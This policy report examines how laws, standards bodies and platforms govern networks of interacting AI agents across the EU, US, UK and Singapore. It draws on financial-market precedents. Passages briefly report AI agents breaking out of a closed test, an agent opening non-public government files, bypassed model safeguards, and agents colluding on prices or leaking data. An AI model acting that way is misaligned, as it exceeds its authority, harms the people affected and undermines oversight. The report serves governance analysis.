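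MCP's maintainers have shown how an optional measure can become compulsory. The specification currently recommends that a login service include its own name in its reply, so that software can detect a reply from the wrong service. The maintainers say a future version will probably require this, and they ask developers to start now. A2A's move to version 1.0 suggests that such a change can take months to reach working software. Version 1.0 was incompatible with the earlier version, and its JavaScript toolkit came out four months after the specification was final.

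### Who decides what becomes compulsory

MCP and A2A now both belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic donated MCP in December 2025, and A2A joined in August (Axios, *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*, 2026).

Bucknall and colleagues found that a few companies hold most of the decision-making power in the foundation. The foundation allows at most eight "platinum" members, and the same eight have held those places since the launch: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each appoints one member of the governing board. The next tier of members shares one seat, and the lower tiers have none. The eight companies also appoint every member of the technical committee. During the first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to the foundation's charter.

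Fewer people have authority over MCP itself. Two lead maintainers have the final say and hold their positions for life. Only they can propose changes to how the project is governed, and the wider community has no procedure for removing them. Below them, six core maintainers decide technical matters. All of these maintainers work for the eight platinum members.

Other projects give users more influence. At the IETF, ten randomly chosen contributors appoint many of the leaders, and contributors can start a process to remove them. Active contributors to Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software in the cloud, elect its steering committee members to two-year terms. Open rules don't guarantee equal influence, though. Between 2010 and 2019, the most active tenth of IETF authors wrote between 32% and 42% of its drafts, and many contributors work for large technology companies.

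Xiong and colleagues view the foundation more favourably. They argue that its main achievement was to move the protocols into a neutral institution early, before the industry had split into incompatible systems. Some evidence supports this. IBM's rival protocol merged into A2A in August 2025, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, seven months before A2A's first stable version. MCP spent only about 13 months under Anthropic's sole control. Seven of the paper's eight authors work for Microsoft, a platinum member of the foundation, so their view of its neutrality isn't independent.

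The two assessments are partly compatible. Moving the protocols into one institution early may well have helped prevent a split, but it didn't change who controls MCP. Anyone can propose a technical change to MCP, but people employed by companies that sell agents must approve it. Bucknall and colleagues warn that the lead maintainers could still steer the protocol towards their own companies' models or block features that would help competitors. A repair shop that wanted every A2A card to name the agent's owner would have no vote, even though it would bear part of the loss from anonymous fraud.

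Concentrated control could also help with security, because two people who agree that an optional check should be compulsory can act much faster than an international committee. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that anyone has abused their position, but they worry that the lead maintainers could equally refuse a security measure that their employers disliked. Elected seats for companies that use agents but don't sell them would reduce this risk without putting every technical decision to a vote. The foundation that oversees Kubernetes already has a separate advisory board for users of cloud software.

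### Privacy, surveillance and exclusion

The clearest objection to agent IDs is that they could be used to track people. If a woman's personal agent contacted a clinic, a trade union and a divorce lawyer under the same ID, anyone who combined their records could learn a lot about her. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could endanger people, deter whistleblowers and discourage unusual ideas. Leaked records could also show attackers which agents are worth hijacking. Chan and colleagues conclude that binding agents to named people won't suit every use.

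One remedy is for a trusted intermediary to hold the owner's name. The clinic would see only that a real person is responsible for the agent, and the intermediary would disclose her name if a court ordered it, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. Chan and colleagues leave open who should be able to request a name and on what grounds. These rules need to be settled before the system starts, because the intermediary will hold a valuable database from the first day.

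The intermediary could also issue a different ID for each organisation an agent deals with, so that the clinic and the lawyer couldn't match their records. This would make it harder to notice one agent cheating several companies. Investigators would need the intermediary's help to connect the cases, which would slow them down but also limit casual surveillance.

Linked logs raise a similar problem for companies. If the marketplace operator stored every member's full log, it would learn each shop's costs and customers and might use that information to compete with the shops. The operator can avoid this by storing only the fingerprints. Each shop would keep its own entries and show the relevant ones to an auditor, who could check them against the operator's fingerprints.

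Many interactions don't need an ID. An agent could read prices anonymously and identify itself only when it placed an order. Even an order could go through without an ID if the buyer paid the $420 to an escrow service, which would hold the money until the headlamp arrived. The dealer would be sure of payment without knowing the buyer's name. Escrow wouldn't protect the dealer from an agent trying to attack its computers, so access to sensitive systems would still require an ID.

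IDs could also shut out small companies. A large agent developer might recognise only the IDs it issues, or refuse to let a shop take its reputation elsewhere. Chan and colleagues compare this to a restaurant that can't move its Yelp profile to Google. A standard can reduce this risk by requiring members to accept any ID that meets it, whoever issued it. The EU's Digital Markets Act already pushes large messaging services to work with smaller ones, but it is unclear whether similar rules could apply to agents.

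Cost is the other barrier for small firms. Free certificates did much to spread encryption on the web, and Bucknall and colleagues suggest free, automated scanning and certification for MCP servers. A similar service for agent IDs would let a two-person repair shop join the marketplace on the same terms as a national chain. The service would also have to verify people and businesses, which is harder to automate than verifying software, so somebody would need to fund that work before the marketplace made IDs compulsory.

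## What do laws and official frameworks require, and from when?

The operator of the repair marketplace can require its members to use agent IDs and shared logs, but only a law can require this of companies that never joined. None of the laws and frameworks below does so. The table gives their status in early December 2026.

| Instrument | Legal force | Start date | Trigger | Object of the check | Who checks |
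|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Binding | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforceable from 2 August 2026 | Putting a model on the EU market | Model | EU AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice for these models | Voluntary | Published July 2025 | A developer signs it | Model, including any tendency to collude | Developer, under the AI Office |
| EU AI Act, transparency | Binding | 2 August 2026 | AI that deals with people or generates content | System | National authorities and the AI Office |
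| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | A listed use, or a role in a regulated product | System, with some analysis of interactions | Often the supplier itself, with outside bodies for some systems; then national authorities |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Binding | Reporting from 11 September 2026, the rest from 11 December 2027 | Selling connected hardware or software | Cybersecurity of the product | Manufacturer, or outside bodies for some products |
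| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Binding | 17 January 2025 | Being a financial firm, or supplying one with IT | Organisation and its IT suppliers | Financial supervisors |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding | 1 January 2027 | Developing a frontier model | Developer and model | State authorities |
| White House accord | Voluntary | 29 September 2026 | A company signs it | Organisation | External auditor and a board committee |
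| Singapore's agentic AI framework | Voluntary | January 2026 | Deploying agents | Organisation and system | The organisation itself |
| UK law as it applies to agents | Binding, with explanatory statements | Already in force; statements from October 2026 | What the agent does | Firm and product | Four regulators |

The EU's high-risk rules are the only binding rules in the table that explicitly call for an analysis of how AI systems interact, and they don't apply until December 2027. Most triggers depend on a release, a purpose or a type of business. None depends on how many agents are connected or whether they belong to different companies.

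### How the EU AI Act treats an agent

The EU AI Act does not define "agent". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that lawmakers chose to regulate "AI systems", whatever their design. An agent counts as an AI system because it works with some autonomy, may adapt after release and can affect its surroundings.

If a company builds an agent on someone else's model, the Act treats the model and the agent separately. The model's developer has the duties for general-purpose models. The agent's supplier has duties that depend on what the agent is for, and a business that uses the agent has its own duties.

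Agents that rank job applicants or assess whether a person can repay a loan are high-risk under the Act. The insurer's claims agent probably isn't, because the Act's list includes AI that assesses risk and sets prices for life and health insurance, but not software that handles claims for hail-damaged cars. The repair shops' bidding agents would be outside the list too, so the marketplace could grow to thousands of agents without any of them having to meet the high-risk rules.

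These agents would still have to meet the transparency rules. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026), chatbots and other interactive systems must now tell people they are dealing with AI. Suppliers must also put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for systems already on the market before August.

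*Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* describes how the Commission would apply the disclosure duty to agents. Nugteren, who works at Microsoft AI, wrote the brief as a fellow at Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Under draft guidelines from May 2026, exchanging actions counts as interaction, just as exchanging words does. If a supplier can't tell whether its agent will meet a person or a program, the agent must identify itself as AI wherever it is likely to meet a person. But a customer who receives a repair quote would not learn from this disclosure that five companies' agents helped produce it.

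### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office, which supervises them, could not enforce these duties for the first year. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) adds that models on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Until then, two agents in the same marketplace can run on models subject to different legal obligations.

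The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train or that the Commission designates. Their developers must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice sets out how they can do this.

The Code refers to interacting agents more directly than the Act does. Nugteren reports that the Code lists collusion and miscoordination among the tendencies that developers should evaluate, and interaction with other AI systems among the relevant abilities. It also gives techniques for safe "ecosystems" of agents as examples of suitable safety measures, so a developer who signs the Code can choose others.

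A developer could follow all of this and still miss a harm that arises only with another company's model. Nugteren cites an experiment by Jones and colleagues (2024) in which Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% for either model alone. This is good evidence that checking each model separately can miss what models can do together. But the experiment tested deliberate misuse by a person combining the two models, so it does not establish that agents would combine in this way unprompted.

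The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market. The Act may therefore not have covered the unreleased research model behind most of the agents in OpenAI's July test. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but lawyers could dispute whether a closed test becomes a real-world one when its agents break out.

### High-risk systems

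High-risk systems have the most demanding rules, which cover risk management, logging, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity and monitoring after sale. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments known as the AI Omnibus, postponed these rules a few days before they were due to apply. According to National Law Review, they will now apply from December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those in employment, education and credit, and from August 2028 to AI inside products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery.

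According to Nannini and colleagues, the Commission had proposed that the duties begin six months after it confirmed that standards or similar aids were available, or twelve months after for regulated products. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around fixed dates, but the duties will not start sooner if the standards are finished early.

Under draft guidelines from May 2026, splitting a high-risk system into several agents would not exempt it from being treated as high-risk. If an employer splits its hiring software into one agent that reads CVs, one that scores them and one that writes the shortlist, Nugteren explains, the Commission would assess all three as a single high-risk system because together they influence a high-risk decision. This covers networks in the singular setting, but not separately controlled agents whose dealings harm someone when no single arrangement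 has a high-risk purpose.

Before selling a high-risk system, a supplier must analyse the risks it can reasonably foresee. No supplier can test its agent with every other agent it might encounter, but Nugteren notes that as more agents connect, suppliers will find it harder to claim that interactions were unforeseeable. The brief recommends that suppliers test how an agent behaves under competitive pressure, with conflicting instructions and alongside systems that have different goals. They would also have to state where they had not done this testing. A supplier could meet this standard without access to anyone else's agent.

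Article 72(2) of the EU AI Act requires suppliers' monitoring after sale to include, where relevant, an analysis of interactions with other AI systems. But each supplier sees only its own system's interactions, and the Act provides no mechanism for suppliers to combine their findings.

Incident reports have the same limitation. Suppose that in 2028 an employer's screening agent misreads messages from applicants' personal agents and wrongly rejects hundreds of people. If this counted as a serious incident, the supplier of the screening agent would report it to a national authority. The developers of the underlying models would report to the AI Office if their models were involved and carried systemic risk. The supplier of the personal agents might not have to report anything, because helping someone apply for a job isn't a listed high-risk use. Nugteren adds that the draft guidelines on incident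 reporting give users and researchers no way to report what they notice.

The Omnibus simplifies supervision when one corporate group supplies both the model and the agent. The AI Office now has sole authority over such systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Authority remains divided when a company builds its agent on a rented model. To reconstruct an incident that involves several companies, national authorities can demand documents and source code and investigate jointly across borders, but no rule ensures that they learn of every part of the incident.

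The Act defines serious incidents by outcomes such as death, serious damage to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. A steady rise in repair prices would probably never be reported as one.

### When an agent changes after its assessment

A supplier must have a high-risk system reassessed after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change after release that the supplier did not plan for in the original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Nannini and colleagues apply this definition to three kinds of change, which a hiring agent can illustrate.

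| Change | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The agent picks a different tool from a documented list, or uses details from the current conversation | No, if the supplier foresaw, tested and documented this behaviour |
| The agent updates its underlying model using recruiters' feedback | Possibly, if the original assessment did not cover this learning |
| Over several months, the agent builds up memories or finds new combinations of tools that change whom it shortlists | Unclear, and the supplier may not notice |

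The last case is difficult because EU product law is written for products that change through separate events, such as a software update. An agent's memory can change its behaviour a little every day, without a new version or sale. Nannini and colleagues call this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current framework.

They propose that suppliers take regular snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and rules, and compare its behaviour with its behaviour in the original assessment. Suppose the hiring agent shortlisted 30% of applicants during its assessment, and its supplier agreed to investigate any change of more than five percentage points. If the agent later shortlisted 36%, the supplier could use the snapshots to look for the cause and decide whether the agent needed a new assessment.

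In a network, an agent's results may shift because of something outside the agent. Applicants' personal agents might learn which phrases the hiring agent scores highly, and the share could rise to 40% without any change to the hiring agent. The supplier would notice the shift but find nothing in the snapshots to explain it. The Act's definition refers to a change to the AI system itself, so it is doubtful whether a change in the agents around it would require a new assessment.

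Nannini and colleagues conclude that companies cannot lawfully sell high-risk agents in the EU if they can't trace this kind of drift. They wrote in April 2026, when the high-risk duties were due to begin in August, so the postponement has delayed the conclusion's practical effect. Courts have not yet tested their interpretation. They acknowledge that validated tools for measuring drift in multi-agent systems do not yet exist, so a strict authority could demand evidence that nobody knows how to produce.

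When Nannini and colleagues reviewed the planned European standards in early 2026, the standards did not cover delegation between agents, memory that builds up across sessions, or tools that agents discover for themselves. A company that followed every standard would gain the presumption of conformity for the subjects they covered, but not for these three.

### Other European laws that reach agents

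The Cyber Resilience Act applies to software that connects to a network, so it covers many agents that aren't high-risk. An agent that a company offers purely as a web service may fall outside it. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report a vulnerability within 24 hours if attackers are exploiting it. The law could require a shop's bidding agent to resist hijackers, but it couldn't require the agent to avoid colluding on prices. Nannini and colleagues find that no preventive EU regime requires agents outside the high-risk rules to avoid harming people in normal operation, unless the agent is part of a physical product.

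The group writing this law's standard for web browsers agreed to leave out browsers with agent features for now. Nannini and colleagues, some of whom work on European standards, explain that there is too little experience with the technology to standardise it. The law will still apply to these browsers, so their makers will have to work out for themselves how to comply.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act covers banks, insurers and other financial firms, and also affects the companies that supply their technology. If the insurer were in the EU, its contract with the supplier of its claims agent might have to meet the Act's requirements. European supervisors can also directly oversee suppliers they designate as critical. Few other rules apply to an agent across company boundaries in this way. But the Act would probably not cover dealings between the insurer's agent and the agent of a repair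 shop bidding for its work, because the shop does not supply the insurer's technology.

In February 2026 the Spanish data protection authority published guidance on agents that includes a rule of thumb auditors could already use. An agent should not do all three of the following without human oversight: process untrusted input, access sensitive data and take actions that affect people. A message from another company's agent is untrusted input, so a person should oversee the insurer's agent if it reads such messages, can open customers' medical records and can refuse a claim. The insurer could also remove one of the three, for example by keeping medical records away from the agent that talks to outsiders.

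### The United States

Federal measures on AI agents are mostly voluntary. Biometric Update describes the process under Executive Order 14409 as voluntary, while California law sets binding requirements for the most capable models.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House accord. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for each company. Nobody can enforce it in court. Auditing each company separately would also not test how the different companies' agents interact.

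The federal government has also used its powers against a single company, ordering Anthropic in June to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a report that someone had bypassed the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone for 18 days. A working identity system might have let it block only foreign nationals. Businesses that had built agents on those models would all have lost them at the same time, the kind of shared failure that independent backups are meant to prevent.

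New York's RAISE Act, which covers frontier models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and WXXI News reported that developers must register from November 2026. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. In California, two 2025 bills proposed rules for auditors. SB 813 would have the state approve private bodies to verify AI systems, and AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with the state.

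An annual audit suits a developer's procedures, which change slowly, better than it suits a network. In the earlier example, 5% of a marketplace's agents left each week. At that rate, only about 7% of the agents and 0.5% of the pairs of agents would remain by the next annual audit.

### Singapore and the United Kingdom

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's risks in advance, make people accountable for it, add technical controls and help users act responsibly. As Nugteren notes, it also recognises that interacting agents can create risks for a whole system. Since the framework is voluntary, an organisation that follows it can't assume that the agents it deals with come from organisations that do the same.

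The UK is applying laws it already has. Its four main digital regulators, for competition, finance, data protection and communications, work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The forum's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement of 30 October, sets out how existing rules apply to personal AI agents, which shop or deal with businesses for their users.

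A letter to ministers followed on 16 November. Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) reports that the regulators expect companies to meet all relevant requirements before launch and to check later changes against them. An agent might begin by explaining a household's spending and later help with loan applications. Its supplier could then need authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), even if the product's name and general purpose had not changed. An agent gaining new powers is therefore a reason to check the requirements again, which avoids the difficulty of finding a single launch date.

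The regulators applied this approach when Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK in November. Meta changed its consumer terms after discussions with the competition regulator. It also agreed to a voluntary arrangement for monitoring and reporting to the data protection regulator as the product develops. The case is evidence that regulators can get changes quickly under existing law, though it involved one large company and one product.

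The FCA comes closest to addressing dealings between different firms' agents. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, the regulator expects financial firms to prepare for customers who use agents to deal with them. Firms should work out how to recognise an agent, what its user has consented to and what it may do, and consider whether to accept its payments. The FCA leaves the method to each firm, so banks could adopt different checks, and the developer of a personal agent would have to support them all.

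UK consumers may not yet want agents with this much power. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) cites a survey in a later DRCF report in which 66% of consumers trusted AI to compare prices, but only 11% trusted it to place an order. If people act on these answers, regulators have some time before agents handle most purchases. But surveys about unfamiliar products predict later use poorly, and companies may adopt purchasing agents whatever consumers prefer.

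### Proposals for international rules

National laws are poorly suited to agents that operate across borders. In September the Australian prime minister confirmed that an agent run by OpenAI, an American company, had opened non-public files on a government health statistics portal. A later review found that the agent had not accessed sensitive personal data.

On 21 September, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which contains the demands for mandatory testing and independent evaluators described earlier. It also asks governments to share reports of serious incidents and explore creating an international institution. The institution would set standards, help verify compliance and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. The signatories include Australia, Canada, Germany and the president of the European Commission.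 Biometric Update notes that the United States and China, home to most frontier developers, did not sign.

Five days later, Singapore proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. Its foreign minister cited the International Telecommunication Union as a model for technical standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for verification. Singapore would start with scientific cooperation on comparable tests and cross-border incident reporting. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration urging the UN General Assembly to open negotiations.

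The General Assembly has scheduled an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December 2026, to build support for a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. Any binding convention would therefore come later, and countries would still have to decide whether to recognise each other's evaluations and who could enforce the rules.

The Call's thresholds apply to the abilities of individual models, so a large network of agents with modest abilities might never cross one. Shared incident reports would be more useful for networks. If the insurer were in France, the repair shop in Poland and the supplier of the shop's agent in Singapore, each country's authority might hold one part of the record. Singapore's proposal could give the authorities a common format for exchanging those parts, if it covered incidents in which no single model malfunctioned.

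### Is existing law enough?

UK regulators treat agents as a new way to do things that the law already covers. A firm remains responsible for its legal obligations whether it built an agent or bought one. The Spanish data protection authority similarly says that an agent's autonomy doesn't shift responsibility away from the organisation that decided to use it. Businesses that the DRCF consulted opposed a single rulebook for everything labelled "agent". They wanted duties to depend on what a system does and how autonomous it is, so that a calendar assistant would not need the same checks as a trading agent.

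Nugteren accepts much of this. The brief would leave cartel-like collusion to competition law and other risks to the regulators of energy, health care and finance. For the rest, it mostly calls for guidance on duties already in the AI Act. It also suggests that the Commission could use its existing power under the Act to add agents above a certain level of autonomy to the high-risk list. A suitable threshold would take into account whether an agent can start tasks unprompted and which tools it can access. This would bring more agents under the rules, perhaps including the repair marketplace's, but each supplier would still assess its own agent.

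Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025), in *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*, call the EU's Code of Practice a promising start but only one piece of what is needed. Both work for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on interacting agents. They want IDs, registries and central incident reports for agents, and compare agents to ships, which broadcast their identity, position and speed so that others can avoid them. The comparison is a better argument for shared infrastructure than for any particular limit on behaviour. It is also imperfect, because someone harmed by an agent on the open web may have nothing to trace, whereas a ship can be seen and boarded.

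Compare the Cloud's *Autonomous AI agents are acting without legal accountability, ACM council warns* reports that a brief from the ACM, an international association of computing professionals, found that users typically can't see or revoke their agents' permissions. If so, a law that makes users responsible for their agents would require them to control agents they can't inspect. The brief also found that courts have not yet settled who is liable when an agent causes harm.

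How much these views conflict depends on the harm. If the insurer's agent sends a customer's medical file to a repair shop, data protection law already identifies a responsible company, and a new law on agents would add little. If fifty bidding agents each follow their instructions and repair prices rise by 15%, a competition authority might investigate afterwards. But none of the binding rules in the table would have required anyone to test the agents together or to keep records that could explain the rise.

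Opinions also differ on how soon to fill that gap. The World Bank has advised governments not to wait for technical standards to mature, according to Biometric Update. Nugteren favours running practical pilots, including shared tests in which several suppliers connect their agents, before writing detailed rules. Suppliers that began such pilots in December 2026 would have about a year before the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply, and about twenty months before those for regulated products.

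## Who can act on a harm that no single agent caused?

Companies can obey every law that applies to their agents and still do harm together. Suppose three insurers sell identical car cover for $600 a year to 60,000 customers, and each customer has a personal agent that moves the policy to the cheapest insurer every week. Each insurer's software raises the price by 5% whenever the insurer has more customers than its staff can serve, but a manager must approve any price cut at the next quarterly review. One insurer cuts its price to $590, and all 60,000 agents switch to it. Its software raises the price to about $620, so the agents move to the second insurer, which raises its price to $630, and then to the third, which does the same. After twelve weeks each insurer has raised its price four times, by about 22% in total, though repairs cost no more than before.

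The figures in this example are invented, but Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute describe this kind of loop in markets such as insurance and energy. Every customer's agent chose the cheapest policy, and every insurer followed a pricing rule that made sense on its own. Nobody lied, broke a contract or agreed on prices with a rival. A customer who wanted compensation would struggle to identify anyone to sue, and a regulator who examined one insurer would find nothing to correct.

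### Why fault is hard to assign

Courts and regulators usually hold a company responsible for risks that it could foresee and control. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that agents make risks harder to foresee and to control.

Part of the problem is that knowledge and control are split among different companies. The developer of a model knows its weaknesses but not that an insurer will use it to set prices. The software firm that adapts the model knows the insurance business but not how this insurer is staffed. The insurer knows its own staffing but may never learn about the model's weaknesses, because suppliers keep such information confidential. In the price loop, knowledge is even more scattered, because rival insurers and 60,000 customers hold the missing information.

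A regulator can avoid arguing about what a company could have foreseen by holding it responsible for results, whatever caused them. European data protection law largely works this way. The Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the data protection authority rejected this defence. However, this kind of duty requires a result that the law can assign to one organisation, and in the price loop each insurer's own result is a lawful price.

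Such duties are also less strict in practice than on paper. Reed and colleagues explain that companies following regulators' published guidance can often expect lighter treatment when something goes wrong.

Current rules can discourage companies from looking for problems. If an insurer closely monitors its AI agents, a regulator can use the logs to prove that it knew about a fault, whereas without monitoring the regulator would have to argue that it should have known. The same logs may count against the insurer under financial, data protection and AI law at once.

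Reed and colleagues would start by having companies share information along the supply chain. UK financial firms must already make sure that their outsourcing suppliers disclose serious problems, cooperate with the regulator and open their data and premises to inspection. Suppliers responded by offering contracts written for financial customers. AI suppliers may resist similar terms because they can't predict everything an agent will do.

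Regulators can also supervise suppliers directly. Under the UK's critical third parties regime, the Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the financial system. The supplier must then assess itself every year, test disaster scenarios and practise handling incidents. In July 2026, Reed and colleagues expected the Treasury to designate major AI providers by the end of the year. They warn that a foreign supplier's government may object, and that a supplier with customers in many countries could face contradictory rules.

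One proposed test for duties of reasonable care is whether the agent did at least as well as a human would have in the same situation. UK law already uses a similar test for self-driving cars. The test gives a court a human standard for comparison, but each insurer's software would pass it, because a competent pricing manager might well follow the same rule.

Their remaining proposal is to supervise many firms continuously while their agents run, and it is the only one that would reveal the price loop. Reed and colleagues suggest that staff at the major AI providers may be the only people with enough expertise to analyse risks across the whole system. Those companies would then be judging risks they help to create. Microsoft, a large seller of AI services, funded the research, though the authors take responsibility for the views expressed.

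### What a firm, a platform and a public body can each do

Reid and colleagues group controls by who can apply them. The table is based on their examples and adds what would be left for a public body to do.

| Harm | One firm | Shared platform | Public body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies' agents interpret "deadline" differently | Make its agent ask before acting | Define the word for all members and test their agents together | Little to add |
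| Agents use up a shared resource | Limit its own use and lose out to firms that don't | Set quotas or charge for use | Protect resources that several platforms draw on |
| Sellers' agents keep prices high | Inspect its own agent's reasoning, although it profits from the result | Watch for prices that rise together and suspend the agents | Investigate when the platform profits too |
| Customers' agents all switch at once | Keep spare staff | Delay switches or pause trading | Coordinate pauses across platforms |
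| One model fails at many companies | Keep a backup on a different model | Limit each model's share among its members | Track dependence across whole industries |

A firm can fix misunderstandings by itself and has reason to, because it loses money from them. It has much less reason to restrain an agent that is helping it. If one company's agents take less from a shared reservoir, its rivals' agents can take more, and the reservoir still runs dry. Firms have even less reason to stop collusion, because every colluding seller gains and only the customers lose. Reid and colleagues therefore want the platform to make monitoring compulsory for all its members.

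They also suggest circuit breakers, automatic rules that slow or stop activity when a measurement passes a limit. The operator of a shared resource would keep the exact trigger secret so that agents can't stay just below it. A compulsory delay between an agent's decision and its effect can break a feedback loop earlier. If customers' agents could change insurer only once every three months, the weekly cycle of price rises could not start. But the same rule would trap customers for three months with an insurer that treated them badly.

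However, platforms can profit from the harm. A marketplace that takes a 5% commission earns $20 on a $400 repair and $24 if collusion raises the price to $480. A platform also sees only its own market. If customers' agents compare insurers through ten websites, each website sees about a tenth of the switching and may not recognise the loop.

### What the stock market did after 6 May 2010

Share trading is the best-documented case of automated systems causing harm together, and US regulators had powers over nearly everyone involved.

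At 2.32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, an investment fund started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose software trades within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The fall in prices spread from futures to shares, and Reid and colleagues put the temporary loss at roughly $1 trillion.

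An automatic rule at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds at 2.45 p.m., and futures prices then began to recover. Some individual shares kept falling for several more minutes. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% higher or lower than moments earlier.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulate US share and futures trading, took almost five months to publish this account. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the next year, but economists still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash. Even with identified brokers and detailed records, investigators needed years to establish that at least one participant had broken the rules.

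The safeguards that followed arrived at very different speeds.

| Safeguard | Date ordered or approved | Date in use | Time from crash to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute pause when a share moves 10% within five minutes | 10 June 2010 | Mid-June 2010 | About five weeks |
| Market access rule: brokers must check orders before they reach an exchange | 3 November 2010 | Mostly from 14 July 2011 | 14 months |
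| Price bands that block trades too far from recent prices | 31 May 2012 | From 8 April 2013 | 35 months |
| Consolidated audit trail: one record of orders and trades across all exchanges | 11 July 2012 | First broker reports in June 2020, complete in May 2024 | 10 to 14 years |

The pause came quickly because a few exchanges ran the trading systems and could add it to their own software. It also had a precedent in the market-wide pauses that followed the crash of 1987. Those did not take effect on 6 May because the overall fall stayed just short of the 10% threshold. Regulators first applied the new pause to shares in the S&P 500, later extended it and eventually replaced it with price bands. A rough first version was useful because the exchanges could change it easily.

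The audit trail required competing exchanges to agree on a design, a contractor and how to split the cost. Thousands of brokers had to report in a common format and synchronise their clocks. The SEC didn't approve the detailed plan until 2016, and the exchanges replaced their first contractor in 2019. Shared records were therefore far harder to add to a working market than a price limit, which fits the earlier comparison of a log format and a price limit in the repair marketplace.

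The market access rule had applied for over a year when the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of Knight's eight servers, and an old program on that server started running again. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight made more than four million trades in 45 minutes. Before the market opened, its systems had sent staff 97 automatic emails that pointed to the error, but nobody acted on them. The SEC found that Knight's controls fell short of the rule, and Knight paid a $12 million penalty in 2013.

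Knight Capital's failure began inside one firm, so better controls there could have prevented it. In the flash crash, the firms' trading programs could have driven prices down together even if each firm had passed an inspection of its own order limits. The market therefore needed safeguards that covered trading across firms as well as controls within each one.

Agents on the open web do not act through an exchange that could pause or cancel their actions. A stock exchange can cancel a trade, but nobody can undo the disclosure when an agent sends a customer file to a stranger. Brokers also need licences, which they can lose, while anyone with a computer can run an agent. Unusual activity is harder to measure too. A 10% fall in a share price means the same thing at every exchange, but there is no equivalent unit for an unusual number of emails or deleted files.

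Banks and payment networks are the nearest thing to an exchange, because many agents have to go through them to spend money. AI Frontiers reports on a workshop in August 2026 that the Center for AI Safety and Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, hosted for 25 people from universities, AI companies and public bodies. The workshop informed several proposals, including limits on what agents can do in financial systems, so that a rogue agent can't acquire large sums. Such limits would cover payments well but not harms that involve no money.

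### Supervision across firms

A supervisor can find patterns too faint for any one company to notice. For example, 40 insurers might each see an average of two unexplained agent errors a month. If an update to a shared model raised that average to three, few insurers would suspect anything, because even at the old average each would see three or more errors in about one month out of three. A supervisor who added up the reports would find about 120 errors instead of the usual 80. If the errors were normally independent, chance would produce a total that high less than once in 10,000 months.

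Reed and colleagues report that the Mills Review, a 2026 review for the UK's financial regulator, recommended that supervisors use AI agents to help them. Without this help, human supervisors would struggle to read so many logs in time to act. But if the supervisor's agents run on the same model as the insurers' agents, they may miss the same errors. Fixed rules, such as an alarm when total errors rise by a quarter, would provide a check that does not depend on any model.

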